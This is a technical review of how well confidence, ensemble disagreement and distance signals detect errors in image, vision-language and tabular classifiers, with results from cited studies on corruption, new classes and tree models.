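Training ensemble members separately does not guarantee that their predictions will differ either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that such members gave practically identical probabilities. It attributes the ensembles' modest gains to more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. A developer can check for this without labels by measuring disagreement on new inputs, since disagreement that is close to zero everywhere cannot show which predictions are unreliable.

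### Tests of ensembles in 2019 and 2021

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison of these methods under distribution shift. It computes confidence and entropy from the averaged predictions, so its results show the value of averaging but don't test disagreement as a separate signal.

For images, they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. For tables, they used Criteo, a click-prediction dataset of 37 million online advertisements with 13 numeric and 26 categorical columns. They simulated shift by replacing some categories with random ones. The table gives the median calibration error over the shifted versions of each dataset (lower is better).

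| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

The ensemble's advantage on images was larger under severe corruption. The 75th percentile of calibration error across the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets was 0.110 with the ensemble, 0.174 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.288 with a single network. On the advertisements, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, but it ranked clicks better at most levels of shift. Its Brier score was also better until more than 60% of the categories were random, when dropout scored better.

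In a text experiment, a small recurrent network was trained on ten newsgroup topics and tested on ten others and on unrelated sentences. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics, and it had the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy. Last-layer dropout did worse than the single network and made more confident errors. On images, most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members.

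Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested these methods as runtime monitors, which they call supervisors. The tests covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet, with both ordinary and corrupted images. They set each monitor's threshold to reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions on validation data, and scored the monitor by the harmonic mean of its coverage and its accuracy on accepted inputs.

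Every monitor generally raised accuracy on the inputs it accepted, but none was best in every case. Weiss and Tonella ranked 11 combinations of method and signal on the three tasks for which they trained the networks themselves. An ensemble with the variation ratio, which is the share of members whose predicted class differs from the ensemble's, had the best average rank, 3.9. MSP from a single network was second at 5.1, ahead of every version of Monte Carlo dropout, and was the best choice for traffic signs. An ensemble with mutual information was last at 7.8, which is consistent with Bernardino and Aparicio's simulation.

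The variation ratio needs only predicted classes, so it works with black-box access. But with five ensemble members it can take only a few values, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 members or dropout passes gave nearly the same results as many more, except with the variation ratio.

Their ImageNet networks were already trained, so they could test dropout but not ensembles on them. Gillis and Spadon tested pretrained backbones only with several heads. It is therefore unclear how well disagreement works when a developer fine-tunes several complete copies of one pretrained network. The copies would differ more than heads on a fixed backbone, but they would inherit the same gaps from pretraining.

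### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original. But doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, so the wider network was still less than half the size of the ensemble.

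*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar data. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had the same Brier score as one larger WideResNet, both on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newer test set of similar photographs (0.210). The ensemble and the WideResNet also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. Across a large collection of networks, ensembles lost about as much accuracy on shifted data as single networks that were equally accurate on familiar data.

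Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same. The increase therefore reflected the individual members' greater uncertainty, which a single network's output can also show.

The Brier score helps to explain this, because the average score of the members minus the score of the ensemble is exactly the variance between the members' predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and three members assign probabilities of 1, 1 and 0 to the correct one. Their Brier scores are 0, 0 and 2, an average of 0.667, while the ensemble scores 0.222. The difference, 0.444, is the variance summed over the two classes. The variance therefore measures how much averaging the predictions improves the score, and the correlations suggest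 that a larger network helps on the same inputs.

Dern and colleagues proved a similar result for simplified regression models with more parameters than training examples. An infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is the expected squared difference between a small model and the infinitely wide one, so it measures the effect of extra capacity rather than a lack of data. The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained, so it does not directly cover deep classifiers.

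The two sets of experiments are compatible. Abe and colleagues show only that some larger networks can match an ensemble, and they acknowledge that finding one isn't always easy, so training several copies of a network that already works may be simpler. Their comparison also doesn't show which option makes the better monitor. They measured accuracy, calibration and the quality of the probabilities, but not AUROC for failure detection, and their shifted images all belonged to known classes.

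### Agreement under small changes to the input

Altering the input produces several predictions without training extra networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, from October 2026, tested whether a prediction that stays the same under small changes to the image is more likely to be right. It ran each image through the classifier seven times, once unchanged and once after each of six alterations: a 2-degree rotation, a slight increase in brightness, a slight increase in contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression.

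Label stability is the share of the six altered copies that keep the original predicted class. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in MSP. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors on ordinary images, averaged over up to four datasets.

| Classifier | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, fixed backbone | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
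| Transformers, fixed backbone | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| One head of a last-layer ensemble | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The seven passes took 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass, yet consistency did worse than MSP in every group. Averaging the five heads of the last-layer ensemble raised the AUROC of MSP only from 0.851 to 0.854, as expected, since the heads are nearly identical.

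Consistency adds little because it mostly restates confidence. The paper proves that a change to the input can alter the predicted class only if

gap between the top two logits ≤ √2 × distance the logits move

For example, moving the logits by a distance of 1 can change the predicted class if they are 9, 8 and 3, but not if they are 4, 2 and 1. MSP already rates the first prediction as riskier. Label stability would add information if the logits moved further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap between the top two logits. They barely did, and the distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. Adding label stability changed the AUROC by only 0.001 in a model that already used MSP and the gap.

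Wrong predictions can also be stable. When the researchers removed 98% of the training images of birds and cats, the classifier recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its label stability on those images was still 0.82.

Averaging the predictions for altered copies of an input worked better than measuring their agreement. With flipped and slightly shifted images, the averaged confidence reached an AUROC of 0.939 on the networks trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.920 for ordinary MSP. In another group of 13 networks, averaging made no difference.

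Consistency was more useful when the confidence itself was distorted. On noisy images, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the gap between the top two logits. Blurring was the most informative change, probably because it removes some of the noise, exposing predictions that depended on it. But when the researchers trained a combined signal on other corruptions and tested it on noise, adding consistency raised AUROC by only 0.002.

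Consistency also separated images altered by a weak adversarial attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. An attacker who knew about the monitor could make the altered images more stable than clean ones, but most of those attacks failed to change the prediction.

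## How signals behave and fail on image classifiers

No signal works equally well on every image classifier, but maximum softmax probability (MSP) comes closest. Shin and Kim compared 19 signals on five networks trained on ImageNet, looking for information that MSP lacks. Each network classified 77 test sets from three sources:

- ImageNet-C supplied 75 sets, which apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths.
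- ImageNet-A contains natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that its makers chose because they fooled a classifier.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons and paintings.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over the 77 sets. The corrupted images dominate these averages.

| Network | Type | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Trust Score |
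|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.854 | 0.774 | 0.423 | 0.492 | 0.826 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 0.830 | 0.662 | 0.782 | 0.726 | 0.827 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 0.853 | 0.760 | 0.807 | 0.726 | 0.836 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.839 | 0.802 | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.784 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Convolutional | 0.832 | 0.675 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.807 |

The nearest-neighbour column uses Shin and Kim's detailed results, which disagree with their summary. The summary has 0.525 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.684 for EfficientNet-B4.

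MSP has the highest average AUROC on every network, between 0.83 and 0.85. The Trust Score, a ratio of two distances, comes second on all but ResNet-50. Across 385 combinations of network and test set, it matched or beat MSP in only 17 by AUROC but in 130 by excess AURC. Excess AURC gives most weight to the most confident errors, so the Trust Score probably ranks some of those errors better than MSP does and the rest worse.

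### Why distance works on some networks and not others

The difference between convolutional networks and transformers does not explain these results. Mahalanobis distance does reasonably well on Swin-B and fails on ViT-B/16, although both are transformers. Convolutional networks can also produce results below chance, as when the nearest-neighbour signal scored 0.30 and 0.26 on two of them with corrupted CIFAR-100 images. ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing energy, lowered energy's AUROC on ResNet-50 from 0.80 to 0.25 but hardly changed it on ViT-B/16.

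Shin and Kim looked for an explanation in how the features are distributed. They removed the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measured the excess kurtosis of the remainder within each class. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and higher if extreme values are more common. They then used three models of the predicted class to score how typical each image's remainder was of that class. The table gives the AUROC of each model. DINOv2 is a transformer that learned its features without class labels.

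| | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess kurtosis | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 2.07 |
| Gaussians with a shared covariance | 0.728 | 0.707 | 0.766 | 0.754 |
| Gaussians with separate covariances | 0.748 | 0.735 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| Nearest neighbours within the class | 0.747 | 0.729 | 0.771 | 0.760 |

A separate covariance matrix for each class works better than a shared one when the features are nearly Gaussian, but worse when extreme values are common, because the separate matrices overfit those values. The nearest-neighbour model is best or close to best in all four cases because it makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution.

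These differences, however, are only about 0.02, far too small to explain the gap between 0.42 on ViT-B/16 and 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B. Mahalanobis distance also does worst on the network whose features fit its Gaussian assumption best. The gap may arise partly because the ordinary Mahalanobis signal uses the distance to the nearest class, even when the network predicted a different one. In Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 points, more than any other design choice. The Trust Score also uses the predicted class, and it still works on ViT-B/16.

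An AUROC of 0.42 means that errors tended to lie closer to a class mean than correct predictions did. Reversing the signal would not reliably fix this, because its direction depends on the images. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.80 with the same ViT-B/16 on ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs of everyday objects.

Fine-tuning, the last stage of training, also affects how well a signal works. Müller and Hein tested two versions of ViT-B/16 on images of unknown classes. Shin and Kim report that the versions had the same size and pretraining data and differed only in fine-tuning. With Mahalanobis distance, the false positive rate (the share of unfamiliar images accepted) was 25.7% for one version and 54.2% for the other. On the version with the lower rate, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.42 for failure detection, which is worse than guessing. A signal can therefore be very good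 at recognising unfamiliar objects but poor at finding errors on the same network.

### Classifiers that match images to class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without any training on the task's own labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector *v* and another that turns a text into a vector *t*. For each class, the developer writes a short text such as "a photo of a husky". The logit of class *c* is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, divided by a temperature τ:

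z_c = cos(v, t_c) / τ

The softmax then works as usual, so MSP depends on which names are on the list. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a photograph of an American Eskimo dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "husky", 0.28 with "Eskimo dog" and 0.20 with "cat". CLIP wrongly predicts "husky" with 88% confidence. If the developer leaves "Eskimo dog" off the list, confidence in the same wrong answer rises to 99.995%.

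The wording of the class names also matters. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) replaced the 1,000 ImageNet names with broader categories. The AUROC of MSP was at least 0.81 with the original names, but 0.72 with 548 categories and 0.68 with 299. Accuracy with the broader categories was only 33% and 19%, respectively, although there were fewer classes to choose from.

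Their own signal compares the image with other images as well as with text. It works as follows:

1. Encode labelled images of each class with CLIP and reduce the vectors to 128 dimensions.
2. Fit one Gaussian to each class.
3. For a new image, turn the densities under all the Gaussians into class probabilities, and take the probability *s* of the class that CLIP predicted.
4. Compute the signal as 1 − (MSP + s)/2.

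With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, this raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 on ImageNet and from 0.63 to 0.96 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Ten labelled images per class were enough to beat earlier methods on ImageNet.

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small network to predict whether CLIP is wrong. The network's input is the image vector, the text vector of the predicted class, and a weighted average of the text vectors of all classes, with weights that depend on the image. On ImageNet, ViLU had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.81 for MSP. Averaged over 13 datasets, its false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 40.7 points lower than MSP's.

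Most of this gain depends on labelled images from the task. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU only on captioned images from the web, its false positive rate averaged 68.6% across 12 datasets, against 70.5% for MSP. MSP had the lower rate on four of the 12, including cars (73.4% against 84.1% for ViLU), although they describe the improvement as consistent across all 12.

A developer with labelled images could also use them to improve the classifier. On EuroSAT, where CLIP is right only 36% of the time, Lin and colleagues' Gaussians amount to a second classifier trained on satellite images. Their signal therefore partly measures whether CLIP agrees with a classifier better suited to these images.

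A monitor trained on one kind of image may also fail on another. In *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained ViLU on ImageNet and tested it on renditions and corrupted images. They compared it with an adaptive monitor that models the image vectors with one Gaussian per class. The adaptive monitor uses these Gaussians to compute how unusual an image is and how evenly its probability is spread over the classes. A small network then combines both numbers with the image vector. The monitor updates the Gaussians after each new image, using its own estimated class probabilities instead of labels.

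| Test images | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ViLU | AUROC, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.808 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 74.3% | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 46.8% | 0.721 | 0.734 | 0.863 |

CLIP's accuracy rose with the move to renditions, but ViLU lost its entire advantage over MSP. Zhou and colleagues found that ViLU tended to assign a high risk to cartoons whether or not CLIP had recognised them.

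Much of the adaptive monitor's advantage comes from adaptation itself. When Zhou and colleagues added a separate adaptation method to ViLU, its AUROC rose to 0.841 on renditions and 0.805 on corrupted images. Two of their baselines, including temperature-scaled MSP, have exactly the same scores on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet, which suggests a copying error. Because the Gaussians learn from unlabelled images, a long run of misclassified images could pull them towards the wrong classes.

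### Blur, noise and weather

Corruption lowers a classifier's accuracy much more than it lowers the quality of MSP as a signal. The table gives the AUROC of MSP in Shin and Kim's tests, averaged over the corruptions of each type.

| Network | Ordinary images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Renditions | Natural adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.827 | 0.684 |
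| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.669 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.837 | 0.698 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.849 | 0.824 | 0.554 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.624 |

Within each corrupted test set, every image has the same kind and strength of corruption. A signal that only recognises blur therefore cannot separate the blurred images that the network misclassified from those it classified correctly. This puts distance signals at a disadvantage. They do better on renditions, where three networks had a slightly higher AUROC with nearest neighbours than with MSP. The best single signal there was fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. It beat MSP on all five networks, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.87.

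When a camera degrades gradually, a monitor may be able to give a warning before the classifier starts to fail. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, studied this for driver-assistance cameras using YOLOv8, an object detector that locates objects in an image as well as classifying them. Aher applied 12 artificial degradations to driving images, raising the severity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and considered the detector to have failed once its accuracy score had dropped by 20%.

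Aher's monitor is a network trained to estimate the severity sᵢ of each degradation from a single image. It combines the estimates into a health score:

H = Πᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^wᵢ

The weights wᵢ reflect how dangerous Aher judged each degradation to be, from 0.76 for image compression to 1.84 for an obstructed lens. At a severity of 0.2, health (H) is 0.84 with compression and 0.66 with an obstructed lens. The monitor warns when H falls below 0.8. The table compares the monitor with two simpler signals. Lead is the difference in severity between the warning and the detector's failure.

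| Signal | Correlation with detector accuracy | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 0.90 | No early warning |
| Distance from clean images in feature space | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Trained monitor | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The detector's confidence tracked its accuracy closely but fell too late to give a warning. Distance from clean images gave an earlier warning, though it was less closely related to accuracy. Monitoring distance as well as confidence can therefore reveal a degrading sensor sooner.

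The trained monitor's lead is less impressive than it looks. The monitor was trained on the same 12 artificial degradations used in Aher's test, while the distance signal had no such training. It also gave warnings for all 12, but the detector never reached the failure threshold under five of them: defocus blur, glare, vignetting (darkened corners), sensor noise and exposure changes. For compression, the lead was 0.9, so the warning must have come at a severity of 0.1 or less, where health should still be at least 0.92 according to the formula. The longest lead therefore came from overestimating the damage. Motion blur gave a lead of only 0.1.

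On real driving photographs, the monitor recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84%. The test did not measure whether the monitor's warnings came before detection failures.

### New cameras and scanners

A new camera or scanner changes every image it takes, so a distance signal may rise for all of them, including those the model still classifies correctly. A threshold set using images from the old device may then reject far too many.

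There is less evidence on this than on artificial corruption. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a benchmark of medical image classifiers under distribution shift in which no confidence score was best in every setting. A result from one hospital's scanner is therefore weak evidence about which signal to use on another's.

ImageNetV2, a new sample of photographs of the ImageNet classes, is only a partial substitute for a controlled change of sensor. On this dataset, Lin and colleagues' signal kept its advantage over MSP, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.81.

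### Similar classes

In many errors, the classifier confuses classes that look alike. Lafon and colleagues show an American Eskimo dog that CLIP labelled a Siberian husky with high confidence, and a container ship that it labelled an ocean liner. Neither MSP nor a monitor trained only on image vectors detected the error on the ship.

Giving the monitor the predicted class helps considerably. On ImageNet, a monitor with only the image vector had an AUROC of 0.787, below MSP's 0.808. Adding the text vector of the predicted class raised it to 0.888, and adding the other class names raised it to 0.895. A monitor that receives the predicted class can learn which labels are often wrong.

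Shin and Kim found a related pattern in ordinary classifiers, where classes whose correctly classified training images had more scattered features tended to have higher error rates. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.64, depending on the network. A signal that compares every image with the whole training set does not account for this difference between classes.

Very similar classes remain difficult for confidence signals. On a dataset of aircraft models, CLIP classified only 18% of images correctly, and Zhou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 for MSP. ViLU and their adaptive monitor, both trained on labelled aircraft, reached 0.82 and 0.86 respectively.

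### Objects of unknown class

The ranking of the signals reverses when images show objects from outside the list of classes. Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks, the average false positive rate was 53% for both MSP and energy, but 42% for ViM and 35% for Mahalanobis distance on scaled features.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of signal. With MSP alone, the false positive rate was 72% for a ResNet-50 and 27% for EVA02-L, a large transformer with much more pretraining. However, high accuracy does not guarantee a low false positive rate. A SigLIP network had a rate of 45.5%, although its accuracy of 89.4% was almost as high as EVA02-L's 90.1%.

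Distance can also fail badly. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls together the features of images from the same class, a detector using ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of the unfamiliar images. Scaling the features to equal length cut this to 44.5%. Müller and Hein note that most of the five test sets contain some images of known classes, so some of the images counted as failures may be ones that were accepted correctly.

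### Reliance on background

A classifier that has learned to recognise objects by their usual surroundings can make a confident error when an object appears in surroundings typical of another. Lafon and colleagues show a mailbox that CLIP labelled a birdhouse, and suggest that the plants around it and the shape of its opening misled the model. ViLU gave the prediction a high risk, but MSP did not. This single example can't show how often such errors happen, or whether the plants mattered more than the opening.

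ObjectNet's photographs show objects against unusual backgrounds, at odd angles and from varied viewpoints. Because these change together, results on ObjectNet cannot isolate the effect of background. In Shin and Kim's tests, MSP had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82 on these images, 0.05 to 0.07 lower than on ordinary ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP on three of the five networks, with the largest gain on Swin-B, from 0.794 to 0.822.

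### Confident errors that look typical of the wrong class

The hardest errors to catch occur when an image's features look like those of an ordinary member of the wrong class, as with the misplaced input in the two-dimensional example. Neither confidence nor distance reveals these errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method, which combines MSP with a distance signal, cannot detect them either.

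ImageNet-A probably contains many of them, and every signal does poorly on it. On ResNet-50, MSP scored 0.55, nearest neighbours 0.46 and Mahalanobis distance 0.41, and the best of the 19 signals reached only 0.57. Lin and colleagues' signal, which beat MSP on ordinary, newly collected and corrupted images, fell to 0.69 on ImageNet-A, while MSP scored 0.76. An image that resembles the wrong class gets a high probability from that class's Gaussian, which makes the error look safer.

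Errors on some of these images can still be detected from the network's features. On ConvNeXt-B, the Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.73 on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.70 for MSP. MSP also detects errors better on larger networks. Its AUROC on ImageNet-A rose from 0.66 to 0.68 and 0.72 across three sizes of the same transformer. For errors that can't be detected from the features, Shin and Kim suggest adding a signal from another source, such as the raw image.

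## How signals behave and fail on tabular classifiers

Nearly all image classifiers are neural networks. For tables, developers also use decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and foundation models, and these model types respond very differently to an unusual row.

### Why a tree's confidence ignores extreme values

A decision tree tests one column of a row at a time until the row reaches a leaf. The predicted probability of each class is its share of the training rows in that leaf. Suppose a bank has trained a small tree on 300 loan applicants, with income and debt in thousands of dollars.

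| Leaf | Condition | Repaid | Defaulted | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income up to 50 | 40 | 60 | Default | 60% |
| 2 | Income above 50, debt above 20 | 70 | 30 | Repay | 70% |
| 3 | Income above 50, debt up to 20 | 95 | 5 | Repay | 95% |

An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 5 reaches leaf 3 with 95% confidence. If a new form records income in dollars instead of thousands, the income becomes 60,000, but the row still reaches leaf 3 with the same confidence, because every value beyond the last split on a column produces the same output.

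The error does more harm to poorer applicants. Someone who earns 30,000 dollars and has the same debt belongs in leaf 1, where the tree predicts default with 60% confidence. With the wrong unit, the row reaches leaf 3 and the tree predicts repayment with 95% confidence. Average confidence therefore rises while the predictions get worse. Entropy and margin also miss the error, because they use only the leaf's probabilities. A simple range check would catch it, since no income in the training data was close to 30,000.

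A model with a smooth formula can instead fail by becoming more confident as a feature's value grows. Logistic regression with a logit of 0.05 × income gives 95% confidence at an income of 60 and almost exactly 100% at 600. The tree's confidence at least stays at 95%, but neither model gives a warning.

### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each usually trained on a random sample of the rows and columns, as *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) describes. The trees split each column at different values, so confidence changes in smaller steps and the trees can disagree where training rows are sparse. Beyond the outermost split, however, the output is still constant. If three trees split income at 48, 50 and 55, their votes are the same for an income of 60 as for 60,000.

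Boosted trees also produce a constant output beyond the outermost split. They add up the scores of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, point out that these trees, unlike those of a forest, depend on one another and so cannot serve as separate ensemble members. A developer who wants a disagreement signal can train several boosted models on different random samples.

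Malinin and colleagues also propose a virtual ensemble, which compares the predictions of shortened versions of one model. For example, a model with 1,000 trees might give a prediction after 500 trees, after 600, and so on up to 1,000. The classifier adds up the trees in this order anyway, so these predictions take almost no extra computation. In their tests, ensembles of boosted models detected anomalous rows well but did little to improve the estimate of total uncertainty.

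Disagreement is also a less dominant signal for trees than for neural networks. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) tested both kinds of ensemble on recognising unfamiliar rows. Disagreement was clearly the best signal on every dataset with neural networks, but not always with boosted trees. The paper tentatively suggests that neural networks tend to be confident about unfamiliar rows, whereas in a tree such rows end up in leaves with mixed classes, making each member more uncertain. But an unfamiliar row can also land in the purest leaf, as the row with the wrong unit does in the loan example.

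Another signal made for tree ensembles is the combination of leaves that a row reaches across all the trees. This combination can be unlike any from the training rows even when each leaf is common. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) found that this signal detected deliberately altered rows better than several alternatives on both random forests and boosted trees. It would still miss an income of 60,000 that reaches the same leaves as an income of 60.

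### Neural networks on medical tables

An early test of confidence and disagreement signals on realistic tables gave discouraging results. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained classifiers on two American databases, MIMIC-III from one Boston hospital and eICU from many hospitals, to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They turned 14 clinical variables into 588 columns. They then compared two models of the data itself, an autoencoder and a simple density model, with single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and several kinds of ensemble.

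The first experiment multiplied one randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most of the networks, larger factors made the altered rows harder to detect, when they should have made them easier, and the detection AUROC fell far below chance. The autoencoder, the density model and two kinds of Bayesian network model did detect the altered rows, but one of the Bayesian kinds predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary network.

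The second experiment left a group of patients out of the training data and tested whether the signals could detect that group as unfamiliar. They clearly detected only newborns. Even the autoencoder and the density model missed the other groups, perhaps because those patients were scattered among the rest. The most worrying case was emergency admissions, which the signals detected hardly better than chance and for which the networks' AUROC for predicting deaths was only 0.71 to 0.74.

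The third experiment treated each database as unfamiliar to models trained on the other. The autoencoder and the density model detected this shift best, although the data models had missed a more harmful one. The shift between databases was largely harmless because the classifiers predicted deaths well on both.

Ulmer and colleagues attribute the networks' failures to decision regions that extend without limit beyond the training data, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Averaging several networks widens the uncertain zone between these regions but leaves large areas on either side where the averaged prediction is still confident. These experiments tested OOD detection, not how well confidence separates wrong predictions from correct ones among ordinary patients.

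### Distances between rows

A tree ensemble has no feature vector, so a monitor usually must measure distance on the table's own columns. That distance depends on several choices about how to turn a row into numbers. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* notes that methods built on a network's internal features do not carry over to tables in the same way.

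Euclidean distance between rows depends on the units of each column. With income in dollars, a 30-year-old who earns 40,000 is 2,000 units from a 31-year-old who earns 42,000, but only 108 units from a 70-year-old who earns 40,100. With income in thousands of dollars, the distances become 2.2 and 40, and the order reverses. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes this dependence, and Mahalanobis distance does so automatically. Neither method accounts for how much a column matters to the prediction.

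Numbering a categorical feature's values 1, 2 and 3 imposes an order that may not exist. The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Any two different categories are then √2 apart, so neighbouring postcodes are as far apart as distant ones. If the encoder ignores unknown categories, a new category is all zeros in these columns, which puts it only 1 away from every known category and therefore closer to them than they are to each other.

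Standardising one-hot columns causes a different problem, because a rare but valid category can then outweigh everything else in the row. The step from 0 to 1 is 2 standard deviations wide for a category that covers half the rows, but 10 for one that covers 1%.

**Missing values.** Many pipelines replace a missing value with the column's average. A row in which every value is missing then has a distance of zero from the mean of the training data. Placeholder values such as −1 or 999 can instead make a harmless gap look extreme. A monitor should therefore record which values are missing before the pipeline fills them in.

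**Irrelevant columns.** Columns unrelated to the classes add noise to every distance, as uninformative feature directions do in a network. With 100 independent, normally distributed, standardised columns, the squared distance between two unrelated rows has a standard deviation of 28. A new class that differs by three standard deviations in one further column adds only 9 to the squared distance.

Distance can still work well on small tables, where Jiang and colleagues' Trust Score identified errors better than the classifier's own confidence did.

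### Foundation models and the reliability of confident predictions

A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a network pretrained on a very large number of mostly synthetic tables. It classifies new rows by taking them as input along with a labelled table, called the context, without changing its weights. These models now outperform boosted trees on many small and medium-sized tables.

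De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, tested whether their confidence is equally good. They compared 11 models on 112 datasets using conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted class with a set of possible classes:

1. For each row of a labelled calibration set, compute 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.
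2. Find the value *q* that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new row, include every class for which 1 − p is at most *q*.

If *q* is 0.7, the set contains every class whose probability is at least 0.30. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 give a set of one class, and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give a set of two. As long as new rows resemble the calibration rows, at least 90% of the sets should contain the correct class. This share is also called coverage, but it differs from the share of predictions a monitor accepts.

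The guarantee applies only to the average over all rows. For example, prediction sets with one class might contain the correct answer 60% of the time and sets with five classes 100% of the time, which would make the most confident predictions the least reliable. De Melo Costa and colleagues therefore group the sets by size and report the coverage of the worst group. AUC in the table measures how well the model separates the classes, not how well a monitor detects errors.

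| Models | AUC | Worst-group coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.637 |
| Logistic regression | 0.823 | 0.578 |
| Neural networks trained on each dataset (two) | 0.832–0.833 | 0.508–0.569 |
| Boosted trees (three) | 0.862–0.864 | 0.532–0.544 |
| Foundation models (four) | 0.874–0.890 | 0.494–0.517 |

The foundation models separate the classes best but have lower worst-group coverage than the boosted trees. The difference is at most 0.05, while the reported standard deviation across datasets is about 0.07, so the ranking may well reverse on a given table. On 20 synthetic datasets designed to be noisy and hard to separate, worst-group coverage was 0.614 for foundation models and 0.840 for boosted trees, a much larger gap.

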